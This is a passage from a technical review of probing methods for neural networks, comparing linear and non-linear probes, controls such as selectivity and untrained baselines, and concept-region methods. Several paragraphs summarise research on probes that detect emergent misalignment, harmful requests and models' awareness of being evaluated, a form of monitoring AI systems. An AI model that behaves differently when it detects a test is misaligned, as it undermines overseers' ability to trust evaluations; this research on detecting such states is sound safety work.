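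Later experiments support the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported probe accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5%, depending on the layer, and the probe even worked on a single-layer Othello network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 test games. When it removed each probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy dropped to 33%, so the layer apparently held no second linear copy of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes could also read the board in networks trained on several variants of the rules at once, though less accurately.

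A probe can fail because the analyst chose the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Somebody looking at an Othello board would naturally sort the discs into black and white, but the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour.

An analyst can abuse this lesson by changing the labels until a probe succeeds. Some labels will eventually work, since any hyperplane divides the inputs into two groups and the analyst can always invent a name for each. New labels therefore need support from outside the probe. In Othello, the ownership labels follow from the record of the game, and Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (components that collect information from earlier moves) that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Language models have no rule book to suggest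 better labels, so it is much harder to tell whether a probe for "truthful" failed because the encoding is non-linear or because the concept was badly chosen.

### Common and rare facts

The choice of concept can't explain every failure. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the linearity of factual relations correlates with how often the facts appear in the training text.

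Merullo and colleagues used a more demanding test than looking for a separating hyperplane. To name the capital of France, a model has to turn a middle-layer vector for "France" into a final vector that produces "Paris". They approximated this computation with one linear formula, Ws + b, where s is the subject's vector. For each relation, they estimated W and b by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples. They used the formula to edit a subject's vector, for example so that the model would answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that worked.

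This score correlated at 0.82 with the number of times that a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. The correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 with that of the objects alone. Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the language model OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues also had copies of the OLMo models from different stages of training, and the threshold was the same early and late, so the effect doesn't come simply from longer training.

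For most rare relations, we can't tell whether the model encodes the fact non-linearly or doesn't encode it at all. The relation between a star and its constellation is an exception. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples in the prompt. The causality score was only 44%, so the model often answered correctly when the linear formula failed. But only one other relation out of 24, between a product and its maker, showed such a large gap. And even if a single formula for all stars fails, a hyperplane might still separate the stars in Orion from the rest.

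### Recent language models

Many recent experiments probe for safety-related concepts. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined models that had become broadly harmful after further training on narrow data. Linear probes for harmful behaviour had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.95 on held-out examples, peaking around layers 32 to 48 and falling slightly in the last layers. Probes for the models' self-assessments had AUCs above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. A harmful-behaviour probe trained on one model also did better than chance on each of the others.

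Other researchers have looked for a difference between prompts that test a model and prompts from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and chose the best layer for each dataset on a separate benchmark. It compared the probes with simple rules based on a prompt's length or special tokens, which is important because test questions often have a distinctive format.

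*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reported probe AUCs of at least 0.7 in six models, using 100 test prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real conversations. Random directions, used as a control, had AUCs near 0.5 in every layer. Their average was bound to be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4, but the small spread around it means that a random direction rarely separates the two sets by luck. This control can't rule out that the probes detect a difference in style between the sets.

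### Memorising the answers

The most basic control is to test a probe on held-out examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model began its response, whether the response would go wrong. It had only 100 prompts and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers, so by Cover's theorem a hyperplane could fit almost any labels. The paper therefore split the prompts into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four, choosing the penalty on large weights using only the training parts. It also repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels 200 times for each layer, to measure how well the probes did when the labels were meaningless.

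These steps exclude ordinary overfitting, but a probe can still memorise if the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the first layer of the language model ELMo, then trained probes on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random tag. "Cat", for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

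| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right in sentences it had never seen, so high accuracy on new sentences is weaker evidence than it looks. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Words are apparently easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe on both tasks.

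Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe memorised the real task. The larger neural network probe could memorise the random tags, but it may still have read the real ones from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task is unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the ideal probe for that task only has to memorise.

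*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) shows how much selectivity depends on the concept. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes for the inflection of German words (their grammatical form) had a selectivity of 0.29 at the start of the network and 0.60 at the end. For the lexeme, the dictionary word a form belongs to, selectivity never exceeded about 0.11. This is probably because the lexeme task, like the control, mostly requires learning a separate answer for each word.

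Researchers can design the random labels to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly if copied into a run without the reasoning. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had higher AUCs than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

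### Untrained networks

A probe may also succeed because the concept was already easy to read from the input. To check this, researchers probe a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network reduced the error of linear probes on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Random non-linear transformations can therefore make classes easier to separate, even without training.

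In the Othello experiment by Li and colleagues, linear probes for black, white and empty reached 71 to 73% accuracy on an untrained network, so training the network added only about four to eight points. Nanda and colleagues report just 34 to 37% for their untrained network. That is suspiciously low, because always answering "empty" would have scored about 53% on the original data. The gap probably reflects a difference in how they trained or scored the probe. Their result for "mine" and "yours" is far above both baselines.

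The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) kept a language model's learned word vectors and randomised everything after them, 100 times. In a test of spatial information, a linear readout from the last random layer still explained about 38% of the variation. A researcher who compared the readout only with guessing would have attributed all of that to the layers after the word vectors.

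*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) needed this control for another reason. It used "frozen" probes to test whether a model had learned who does what to whom in a sentence, but training them also changed the word vectors at the bottom of the network. Retraining the same parts of an untrained network showed how much they could achieve without the model's earlier training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a simpler baseline for moral judgements, a classifier trained on the words of each sentence without their order. It required a classifier trained on the activations to beat this baseline by ten percentage points.

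### Shifted datasets

Random labels and untrained networks can't reveal whether a probe has learned a different concept that correlates with the intended one, so researchers also test probes on different data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes failed on simple negations. The probes may have learned another feature that correlated with truth in the training statements. Konz and colleagues had a similar problem when they first trained image probes on the dataset that Fong and Vedaldi had used. Those probes did not work well on photographs from ImageNet, another dataset.

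A probe can still rank examples well when its threshold no longer works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on models from four families and applied them to two successors of each. The AUC stayed about the same, although the direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, so they had learned more than keywords but had not cleanly isolated harmfulness.

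Some probes transfer better. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had confused which obligation belonged to whom in a text. In all six models, the probes still detected this confusion better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, when the names and obligations, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material changed. The probes therefore did not depend on those particular details, but they may have depended on something that stayed the same in all the tests.

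### Interpreting success and failure

A probe that passes all these controls shows that a hyperplane can detect the concept in a particular layer's activations, on inputs like those tested, but not that the network uses what the probe detects. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of an Othello game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than their probes needed to decode the whole board. In those cases, it can't have computed the moves from the complete board. To show that the network uses the encoding at all, they had to shift activations along the probes' directions and check that the predicted moves changed.

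A failed probe is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) probed every layer of two versions of a model that solves arithmetic problems. Linear probes recovered the carries but identified the final digit only 19 to 23% of the time, while always choosing the most common digit would have scored 25%. However, the probes' training gave rare digits as much weight as common ones, which lowers accuracy when some digits are much more frequent. If all ten digits were possible, guessing uniformly at random would have scored 10%, so the layers may encode some information about the answer linearly.

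In other cases, a different kind of probe finds information that a linear one missed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the answer that the language model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to multiple-choice questions. The best linear probe was right 32% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give the activation vectors at different positions in the text, was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe did no better than chance after training on random labels, so it was probably decoding an answer already in the activations rather than computing one itself. The comparison doesn't show that the answer was encoded non-linearly, because the linear probe may have used activations from the wrong positions in the text.

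## Experiments that compare linear and non-linear classifiers

A linear probe can fail because the layer lacks the concept or because a hyperplane is the wrong shape for it. To tell these cases apart, researchers train a linear and a non-linear classifier on the same activation vectors and compare their performance on new examples. Two 2022 papers on image networks reported large gains from dropping the linear assumption. Language-model comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 mostly found small gains or none. The image results are harder to interpret because both papers changed more than the shape of the boundary.

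### From a hyperplane to a region

Crabbé and van der Schaar call the part of latent space that a concept occupies its concept activation region (CAR). Besides their smoothness condition, they require positive examples to greatly outnumber negative ones inside the region, and the reverse outside it.

Finding the region requires a measure of closeness, called a kernel. The authors mostly use the Gaussian kernel, κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²|h − h′|²), which is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. The concept density at a point h is its average closeness to the N positives minus its average closeness to the N negatives:

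ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pₙ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, qₙ),

where the pₙ are the activation vectors of the positives and the qₙ those of the negatives.

For example, the XOR pattern has positives at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negatives at (0, 0) and (1, 1). With γ = 1, the point (0, 1) has a closeness of 1 to itself and 0.135 to the other positive, for an average of 0.57. Its closeness to each negative is 0.37. Subtracting gives a density of 0.20 at that point. By symmetry, the density is also 0.20 at the other positive and −0.20 at both negatives. The sign of the density therefore classifies all four points correctly, which no straight line can do.

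Crabbé and van der Schaar define the region by training a support vector classifier with the same kernel as the density. Like the density, the classifier adds up a point's closeness to stored examples, but it learns a weight for each example and can set many of the weights to zero. It can then skip those examples when classifying a point, whereas the simplest region, everywhere the density is positive, would require comparing the point with every stored example. The TCAR score, their substitute for the TCAV score, is the share of a class's examples that the classifier places in the region.

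The density remains useful because, unlike a yes-or-no classifier, it has a gradient, which can be used to find the pixels in an image that count towards a concept. In a digit recogniser, the pixels that mattered for "loop" and for "curvature" were often the same, with a correlation of 0.71.

A Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, so rotating or shifting the latent space leaves the region unchanged. Stretching one axis can change the region, although no amount of stretching affects linear separability. The accuracy of a kernel classifier therefore depends partly on the scale of each unit's output.

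### Digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on three networks. The first recognised handwritten digits, and its four concepts were loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. The second classified heartbeats as normal or abnormal, and its four concepts were ones cardiologists use to describe abnormal beats. The third, an Inception v3 image classifier, identified 200 species of bird, and its concepts were 112 visual attributes such as wing colour. For each concept and layer, they trained a kernel classifier and a linear one on 200 positives and 200 negatives, then tested both on a balanced set of 100 new examples.

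The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in the deeper layers. The paper attributes this to the deeper layers having fewer dimensions, since Cover's theorem implies that hyperplanes then fit fewer labellings. This explanation suits the digit network, whose last hidden layer has only five units. With ten classes in five dimensions, that layer matches the case Alcala and colleagues analysed, in which there are twice as many classes as dimensions. In their idealised arrangement, a hyperplane could produce only 44% of the possible splits of the ten digits into two groups. A linear probe on such a layer would often fail even if the network treated every digit perfectly consistently.

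The explanation doesn't fit the bird results. The last hidden layer of Inception v3 has 2,048 units, so a hyperplane can almost certainly fit any labels on 400 training images. The gap between kernel and linear classifiers on new images must come from how well the fitted boundaries generalise. The gap also depended on the network. In the same test on ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer is just as wide, the kernel classifiers averaged 89% and the linear ones 87%.

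The training procedures differed too. The linear classifier learned by stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, while the kernel classifier used a standard support vector solver. The paper describes tuning the kernel classifier for the bird data, which made no difference, but describes no tuning of the linear one. A separate case study used a *linear* support vector classifier to look for five grades of prostate cancer in a network that predicted patients' deaths, and it reached 90 to 100% accuracy. Linear separation therefore sometimes worked very well in the paper's own experiments, although the grade was a fairly easy concept because the network received the two scores from which doctors calculate it.

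Another problem is the choice of concepts. In the digit data, every 8 counts as having a loop and every 1 as lacking one, so a classifier that can recognise digits could learn "loop" as a list of digits. A flexible boundary could learn an arbitrary list, such as 1, 4, 5 and 8, just as well. Most of the classifiers beat a control with shuffled labels, but a random list of digits would have been a stricter control, like the random word tags that Hewitt and Liang used.

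### Presence and sensitivity

The paper also compares TCAR and TCAV scores in each network's last hidden layer. For every pair of a class and a concept, it calculates both scores and the true share of the class's examples that show the concept. The table gives the correlation of each score with that share.

| Network | Pairs of class and concept | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
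| Heartbeats | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Cutting out the birds and pasting them onto random backgrounds lowered the TCAR correlation only to 0.82, so the regions didn't rely mainly on habitat.

But the comparison isn't a fair test of linear against non-linear classifiers, because the TCAR score measures how often a concept is present, while the TCAV score measures how often the network's prediction is sensitive to it. If the concept classifier made no mistakes, the TCAR score would equal the true share of examples that have the concept. An accurate TCAV score could still differ from that share. All crows have black wings, for example, but a network could recognise crows by their beaks and ignore the wings, and its TCAV score for black wings would then be unrelated to how often crows have them.

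The last hidden layer makes this difference especially large. Only a linear step and the softmax come after it. The derivative of the probability of class k along a concept vector v is

pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ (wₖ − wⱼ)·v,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j and wⱼ is its weight vector. The sign therefore depends on how v affects class k compared with its closest rivals. If the main rival of a handwritten 2 is a 3, the derivative measures whether more curvature favours 2 over 3. Both digits are curved, so there is no reason to expect a positive answer. This may be why the TCAV score missed the link between "curvature" and the digit 2, which the authors count as an error.

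One could isolate the effect of the boundary's shape by calculating the same score with both classifiers. A linear version of TCAR, which the experiment on prostate grades used, is the share of a class on the positive side of a hyperplane. On ResNet-50, where the two classifiers differed by two percentage points, the linear score would probably have been close to the kernel score.

One could also compare two measures of sensitivity, one using a concept vector and the other using the gradient of the concept density, ∇ρ(h), which points from h towards higher density. Crabbé and van der Schaar define the second measure in an appendix as ∇ρ(h)·∇lₖ(h). With a linear kernel, ∇ρ(h) is the same everywhere and acts as an ordinary concept vector, but with a Gaussian kernel it shrinks to zero at the peak of a cluster, so the most typical examples may have no clear direction. The main comparison with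 TCAV doesn't use this measure.

### Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues kept the question of sensitivity and changed only how they represent the concept, at least in principle. Let c(h) be any smooth function that measures how strongly a concept is present. Many small steps in latent space would raise c by the same amount δ. The shortest is δ∇c/|∇c|², and taking it changes the score of class k by δ times

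CG(h) = ∇c(h)·∇lₖ(h) / |∇c(h)|².

This is the Concept Gradient, which estimates how much the class score changes per unit of the concept. The other possible steps add movements that leave c unchanged. For example, a step could make an object redder and also change its shape, but the shape change doesn't affect its colour.

If the concept function is linear, c(h) = w·h + b, then ∇c is w at every point. The Concept Gradient becomes w·∇lₖ/|w|², while the sensitivity defined by Kim and colleagues is w·∇lₖ/|w|. The two differ only by the constant factor |w|, so their signs always agree.

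The factor can still matter when comparing concepts. In an example from the paper, the first concept equals 100h₁, the second equals h₂, and the output is 10h₁ + h₂, so one unit of the first concept adds 0.1 to the output and one unit of the second adds 1. The Concept Gradient gives these values, but the older sensitivity gives 10 and 1, which reverses the order. In the paper's experiments on real images, however, the choice of scale made almost no difference.

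Bai and colleagues tested non-linear concepts by training a small network on two inputs, x₀ and x₁, each between −1.65 and 1.65. The concepts were sin(0.5388x₀) and sin(0.9198x₁). The output was 0.3633 times the first plus 0.2271 times the second, so those coefficients are the true sensitivities of the output to the concepts. The linear method's mean squared error in estimating them was 0.056, 0.035 and 0.066 in the first three hidden layers, compared with 0.0036 for the Concept Gradient.

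Both concepts in this experiment are linearly separable, although the paper presents the result as a failure of linear separability. Both sine functions only increase over the given range, because the angles stay between −π/2 and π/2. Each concept therefore exceeds a given threshold exactly when its input exceeds a corresponding threshold, so a straight line separates the two cases perfectly. The linear method made errors because it had to predict the concept's exact value, and a sine curve isn't straight. Its scores also measure the change per unit of distance in the layer rather than per unit of the concept, which by itself would produce errors.

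The test on real images used the same bird attributes as Crabbé and van der Schaar. For each photograph, it ranked the 112 attributes by estimated importance and measured recall@30, the share of the bird's true attributes that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would score about 0.27.

| Network | Linear method | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| ResNet50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
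| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of only 6% for the best layers, which doesn't match its table, where the gains are large. Part of those gains may come from extra capacity. To obtain the concept function, the bird classifier was copied, its early layers were frozen and the rest were retrained to predict attributes. Progressively earlier layers were then unfrozen until the accuracy stopped rising. The concept function is therefore several layers of a deep network, which could compute the attributes itself instead of reading them from the layer under study. When only the final, linear layer was retrained, the two methods were equivalent and the advantage disappeared.

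Retraining is also easy with these labels. Every bird of a species has the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, so a network that already recognises species only has to learn which attributes go with each one. Retraining a copy on attributes assigned at random to each species would show how much of the recall this memorising can explain.

Like the correlations for TCAR, recall measures presence. A method that ignored the classifier's output and ranked attributes by how likely the bird was to have them could score very well. The paper's comparison of two ways to handle several concepts makes this concern more serious. Recall was 0.98 when the attributes were treated separately, but only 0.31, barely above chance, when all 112 were treated jointly, so that each got credit only for its effect with the others held fixed.

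The joint method can give odd results. Suppose the output is x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are x₀ and x₀ + 0.1x₁. The output equals 10 times the second concept minus 9 times the first, so the joint method gives the first concept an importance of −9, even though raising x₀ raises the output. The separate method gives about 1 and 1.09. These values seem more sensible as an explanation, but correlated attributes then share credit, which helps when a ranking is scored on every attribute present.

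### Boundary points and distributions

Other methods use more of the geometry while keeping some linear parts. Walker builds a "concept boundary vector" from pairs of activation vectors, one positive and one negative, that mark the boundary between two concepts. Each pair gives a direction from the negative to the positive. The method then looks for the single vector that best aligns with all of these directions.

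Walker compared these vectors with ordinary CAVs in a digit recogniser, using the digits as concepts. A step along the boundary vector from one digit to another nearly always raised the target digit's score more than a step along the CAV. The vector from 3 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 1, for example, should also resemble the vector from 3 to 1, and such sums succeeded more often with boundary vectors than with CAVs.

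This improves how the direction is chosen but still relies on the linear assumption. Walker acknowledges this and chose clearly distinct concepts to make the assumption more plausible. If the positives formed a ball inside a shell of negatives, the vectors from each negative to its paired positive would point inwards from every side and cancel out, so no single vector could summarise them.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, criticise both single vectors and the regions of Crabbé and van der Schaar. They train a separate linear classifier for every image to distinguish the part that shows, for example, a car from the background. They use each classifier's weights as a vector for that image, then group these vectors by clustering or by fitting a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

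The groups revealed structure that one vector for all images would average away. Vectors for "car" split into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Some concepts overlapped, such as bicycles with motorcycles and bears with capybaras. If two concepts truly overlap in a layer, a more flexible boundary won't separate them, so a region with a sharp edge would give a false impression of certainty.

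Subgroups are not evidence against linear separability, because near and distant cars could form two clusters on the same side of a hyperplane. The clusters also consist of classifier weights rather than activation vectors, and those weights depend on the background. A cat on a sofa and the same cat beside a dog would need different weights, because the classifier has to exclude the sofa in one image and the dog in the other. Mikriukov and colleagues want this sensitivity to context because it helps them find unusual images, but it means that two clusters of weights don't necessarily correspond to two clusters of cat activations.

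### Why a flexible probe can do worse

The comparisons on language models are simpler, and most train a linear probe and a small neural network on the same activation vectors and labels. The small network often performs worse than the probe because it has more weights to learn from the same examples. It could in principle always do at least as well, since two ReLU units can reproduce any linear score.

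*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and neural-network probes for misconceptions and concepts in two datasets. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On a dataset of 565 examples, the neural network did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024. On another dataset of 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The labels also differed between the datasets, so size may not be the only reason for the different results. The smaller dataset alone would have given no sign of non-linear structure, but according to the paper, that result doesn't rule it out.

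Which classifier does better also depends on the form of the data. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used linear probes and a neural network to look for spatial relations, such as "left of", in the text half of the image-and-text model CLIP. As a baseline, it trained the same probes on a plain list of the words in each sentence. On these lists, the linear probes scored 0.36 on the paper's measure of spatial information and the neural network scored 0.22. In the second layer of CLIP, the neural network scored 0.21, well above the linear probe, but by the tenth layer its advantage had vanished.

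In the early layers, the non-linear probe was probably working out the relation itself rather than reading a non-linear encoding of it. Those layers are still close to the input words, and 0.21 is about what the same network extracts from the words alone. Neither probe did well in the later layers. The paper reasonably concludes that CLIP had lost the relation by then, at least from the one activation vector that summarises the sentence.

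Linear and non-linear probes can also score about the same because a concept is too easy or too hard. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared linear probes with two-layer networks on 17 concepts in three language models, using activations averaged over all the tokens of a passage. For easy concepts, such as academic tone, both kinds of probe were nearly perfect. For hard ones, such as causation and contrast, both were close to guessing, and the two-layer networks overfitted. A gap could therefore appear only for concepts of intermediate difficulty.

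In Llama and Gemma, the neural network's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than the linear classifier's for frustration, sentiment in film reviews, toxicity and deference. Agarwal also lists legal formality and the frequency of negation among the concepts with such a gap, but elsewhere reports that the neural network did worse on both, so those two results are unreliable.

### Small and consistent gains

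In other studies, the non-linear probe did slightly better in nearly every comparison. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect whether medical statements were true. Averaged over four models, the AUC was 0.741 for linear probes and 0.763 for neural-network probes. The neural-network probes had a higher AUC in all four styles of writing, with the gap ranging from 0.011 for patients' language to 0.039 for clinical notes.

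The paper treats a direction as a good approximation of truth, because the two probes' confidence intervals failed to overlap in only one of 16 conditions. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is a strict test. Two probes tested on the same statements tend to make the same mistakes, so their difference can be statistically clear even when their intervals overlap. The curved boundary scored higher in every style, which suggests that it helps slightly. But a hyperplane can achieve most of either probe's gain over 0.5.

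In some studies, non-linear probes are more accurate than linear ones but lead to the same conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used probes to study how models keep track of direction as a viewer turns. Non-linear probes were more accurate overall, but the same model did best with both kinds of probe, and its accuracy still rose until layer 20 and then fell. A linear probe may therefore be good enough for comparing models or layers, even when it misses some information. The comparison would be misleading only if one model or layer stored more of the concept non-linearly than another.

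Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a classifier that makes the contribution of curvature easier to isolate. It starts with a linear probe and adds terms of increasing degree:

score = b + w·h + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ·h)³ + …

Each squared term depends on the size of the activation along one direction, regardless of its sign, so a single term can detect a concept that forms a band. The authors train the linear part first and freeze it, then train the squared terms and freeze those, and so on. Any improvement over the linear probe must therefore come from the added terms.

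They trained this classifier on nearly 87,000 prompts to detect harmful requests in four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some categories of harmful prompt in some models, it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe. The typical gain is probably much smaller, because 10% is the best result among many combinations of model and category, and the test set had only 1,700 prompts across all categories.

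The classifier can also stop early when its linear part is confident about a prompt, so that only doubtful prompts go on to the higher terms. This version did about as well as the full classifier while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe. The linear part must therefore have been enough for most prompts, and curvature mattered only for a minority near the boundary. For a safety monitor, those prompts may matter most, and it makes no difference whether the model encoded harmfulness non-linearly or the classifier computed it.

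The difference between linear and non-linear probes matters for interpretability, and controls can help explain it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compared the two in 25 language models and six languages. The non-linear probe, a neural network, was slightly more accurate at recognising the dictionary form of a word in most layers. But it was less selective, because its advantage over the linear probe was even larger on random labels than on real ones. Some of its advantage therefore probably came from memorising.

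The paper defines a "linear separability gap" as the neural network's selectivity minus the linear probe's, and this gap was usually negative. A negative gap doesn't show that the encoding is linear. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe and a large neural network had almost the same accuracy on parts of speech, but the gap would have been −21.5 percentage points because the network was much better than the linear probe at predicting random tags. The paper that defines the gap also describes word identity as increasingly non-linear in deeper layers, but those layers may just hold less of this information, since the neural network's accuracy fell along with the linear probe's.

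### When the linear side is not a trained probe

Some of the largest reported gaps come from comparing a non-linear classifier with the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an activation vector from a middle layer, as if the vector came from the last layer. It is linear apart from some rescaling, but unlike a linear classifier, it isn't trained to find the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of a small neural network minus that of the logit lens, and interprets a large gap as non-linear encoding.

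A neural network can find an answer that the logit lens misses even when the answer is stored linearly. Suppose a layer stores the answer along its first axis, while the output step uses only the second. The logit lens would miss the answer, but both a neural network and an ordinary linear probe would find it. The gap between the logit lens and the neural network shows that the information isn't where the output step can use it. To show that the information is non-linear, the researcher would also have to train a linear probe on the same labels and find that it fails.

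*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) has the same limitation, although its evidence that the information exists is strong. It tested six models on 12 tasks, for a total of 72 combinations. The logit lens found the answer in 61 of them. The tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear correction, found it in one more. A two-layer neural network found it in another five, and no method found it in the remaining five.

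In one of the five cases that only the neural network solved, the right answer was among the top ten candidates 8% of the time with either lens and 91% of the time with the neural network. The neural network scored only 35% on a control task, and its test inputs were not in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. The paper concludes that the model encoded the answer non-linearly. But the tuned lens is normally trained to match the model's final output rather than the correct answer, so a linear probe trained on the correct answers might also have succeeded.

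## Concepts found in non-linear form

When a curved classifier outperforms a hyperplane, we learn that a linear probe is missing something, but not what shape the concept has. Researchers have worked out the shape in a few cases. The literature often groups these cases as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, though many of them are still linearly separable. In those, a hyperplane can pick out any single value, such as "Monday", but no single direction describes the whole variable, such as the day of the week. In the other cases, no hyperplane can separate the concept.

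### Food and country on one axis

The simplest example is a small text classifier built as a puzzle, which one person analyzed in a 2026 forum post. Because the network was constructed, it is evidence of what a network can do but not of what ordinary training tends to produce.

The classifier turns a short text into 384 numbers with a standard language encoder. Five more layers then produce eight yes-or-no answers, such as whether the text mentions food, a country or a person. Each answer is right more than 95% of the time. The puzzle is to find the one concept that the 64-unit second layer encodes in an unusual way.

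Linear probes on that layer had AUCs of at least 0.995 for seven of the concepts. For "country", the linear probe's AUC was 0.487, about the same as guessing, while a small neural network reached 0.987. The layer therefore contained the information about "country", but not in a linearly separable form.

"Country" turned out to share an axis with "food". The sign of a text's projection on this axis shows whether the text mentions food. The projection is close to zero if the text mentions a country and far from zero if it doesn't. A simplified version puts the four kinds of text at −3, −1, 1 and 3.

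| Text | Food? | Country? | Projection | Projection squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train was late" | no | no | −3 | 9 |
| "She flew to Peru" | no | yes | −1 | 1 |
| "We ate noodles in Japan" | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| "I made soup" | yes | no | 3 | 9 |

A threshold at 0 separates the food texts from the rest. For "country", the positives are at −1 and 1 and the negatives at −3 and 3. In this band pattern, both groups have a mean of 0, so no hyperplane can separate them, but a threshold at 5 on the squared projection can. In the real classifier, the squared projection on the food axis had an AUC of 0.976 for "country", almost as high as the small neural network's.

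Several simpler explanations of how "country" was represented did not fit the data. None of 63 logical combinations of two other concepts, such as "food or person but not both", matched the labels more than 51.2% of the time. The country texts did not appear to form a single cluster either, since assigning each text to the nearer class average was right only 49.5% of the time. The length of the whole activation vector predicted the labels better, with an AUC of 0.79, which suggested that distance from some centre mattered in certain directions. A quadratic classifier on the eight directions of greatest variation then reached 0.973. One axis, which had a cosine of 0.87 with the food direction, accounted for most of its success.

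A layer with 64 dimensions has enough room to give each of eight concepts its own axis, so lack of space can't explain why two of them share one. The puzzle's maker presumably designed it that way.

The linear probe's complete failure also depended on the test data, which contained the four kinds of text in nearly equal numbers (between 365 and 386 of each). Suppose 80% of the food texts mentioned a country and only 20% of the others did. In the simplified version, the country texts would then average 0.6 and the rest −1.8, and the linear AUC would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The network would be the same, but the probe could partly predict country from food, and an analyst might conclude that the layer encoded "country" linearly with some noise.

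### Tokens stored by size

Ordinary training can also produce codes that depend on size. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to memorise up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, so the vector after the last token has to contain the whole sequence. While repeating the sequence, the network receives each output as its next input.

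The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored each token's identity in the direction of a vector and the token's position in the vector's size. The paper calls this an onion representation because the network reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

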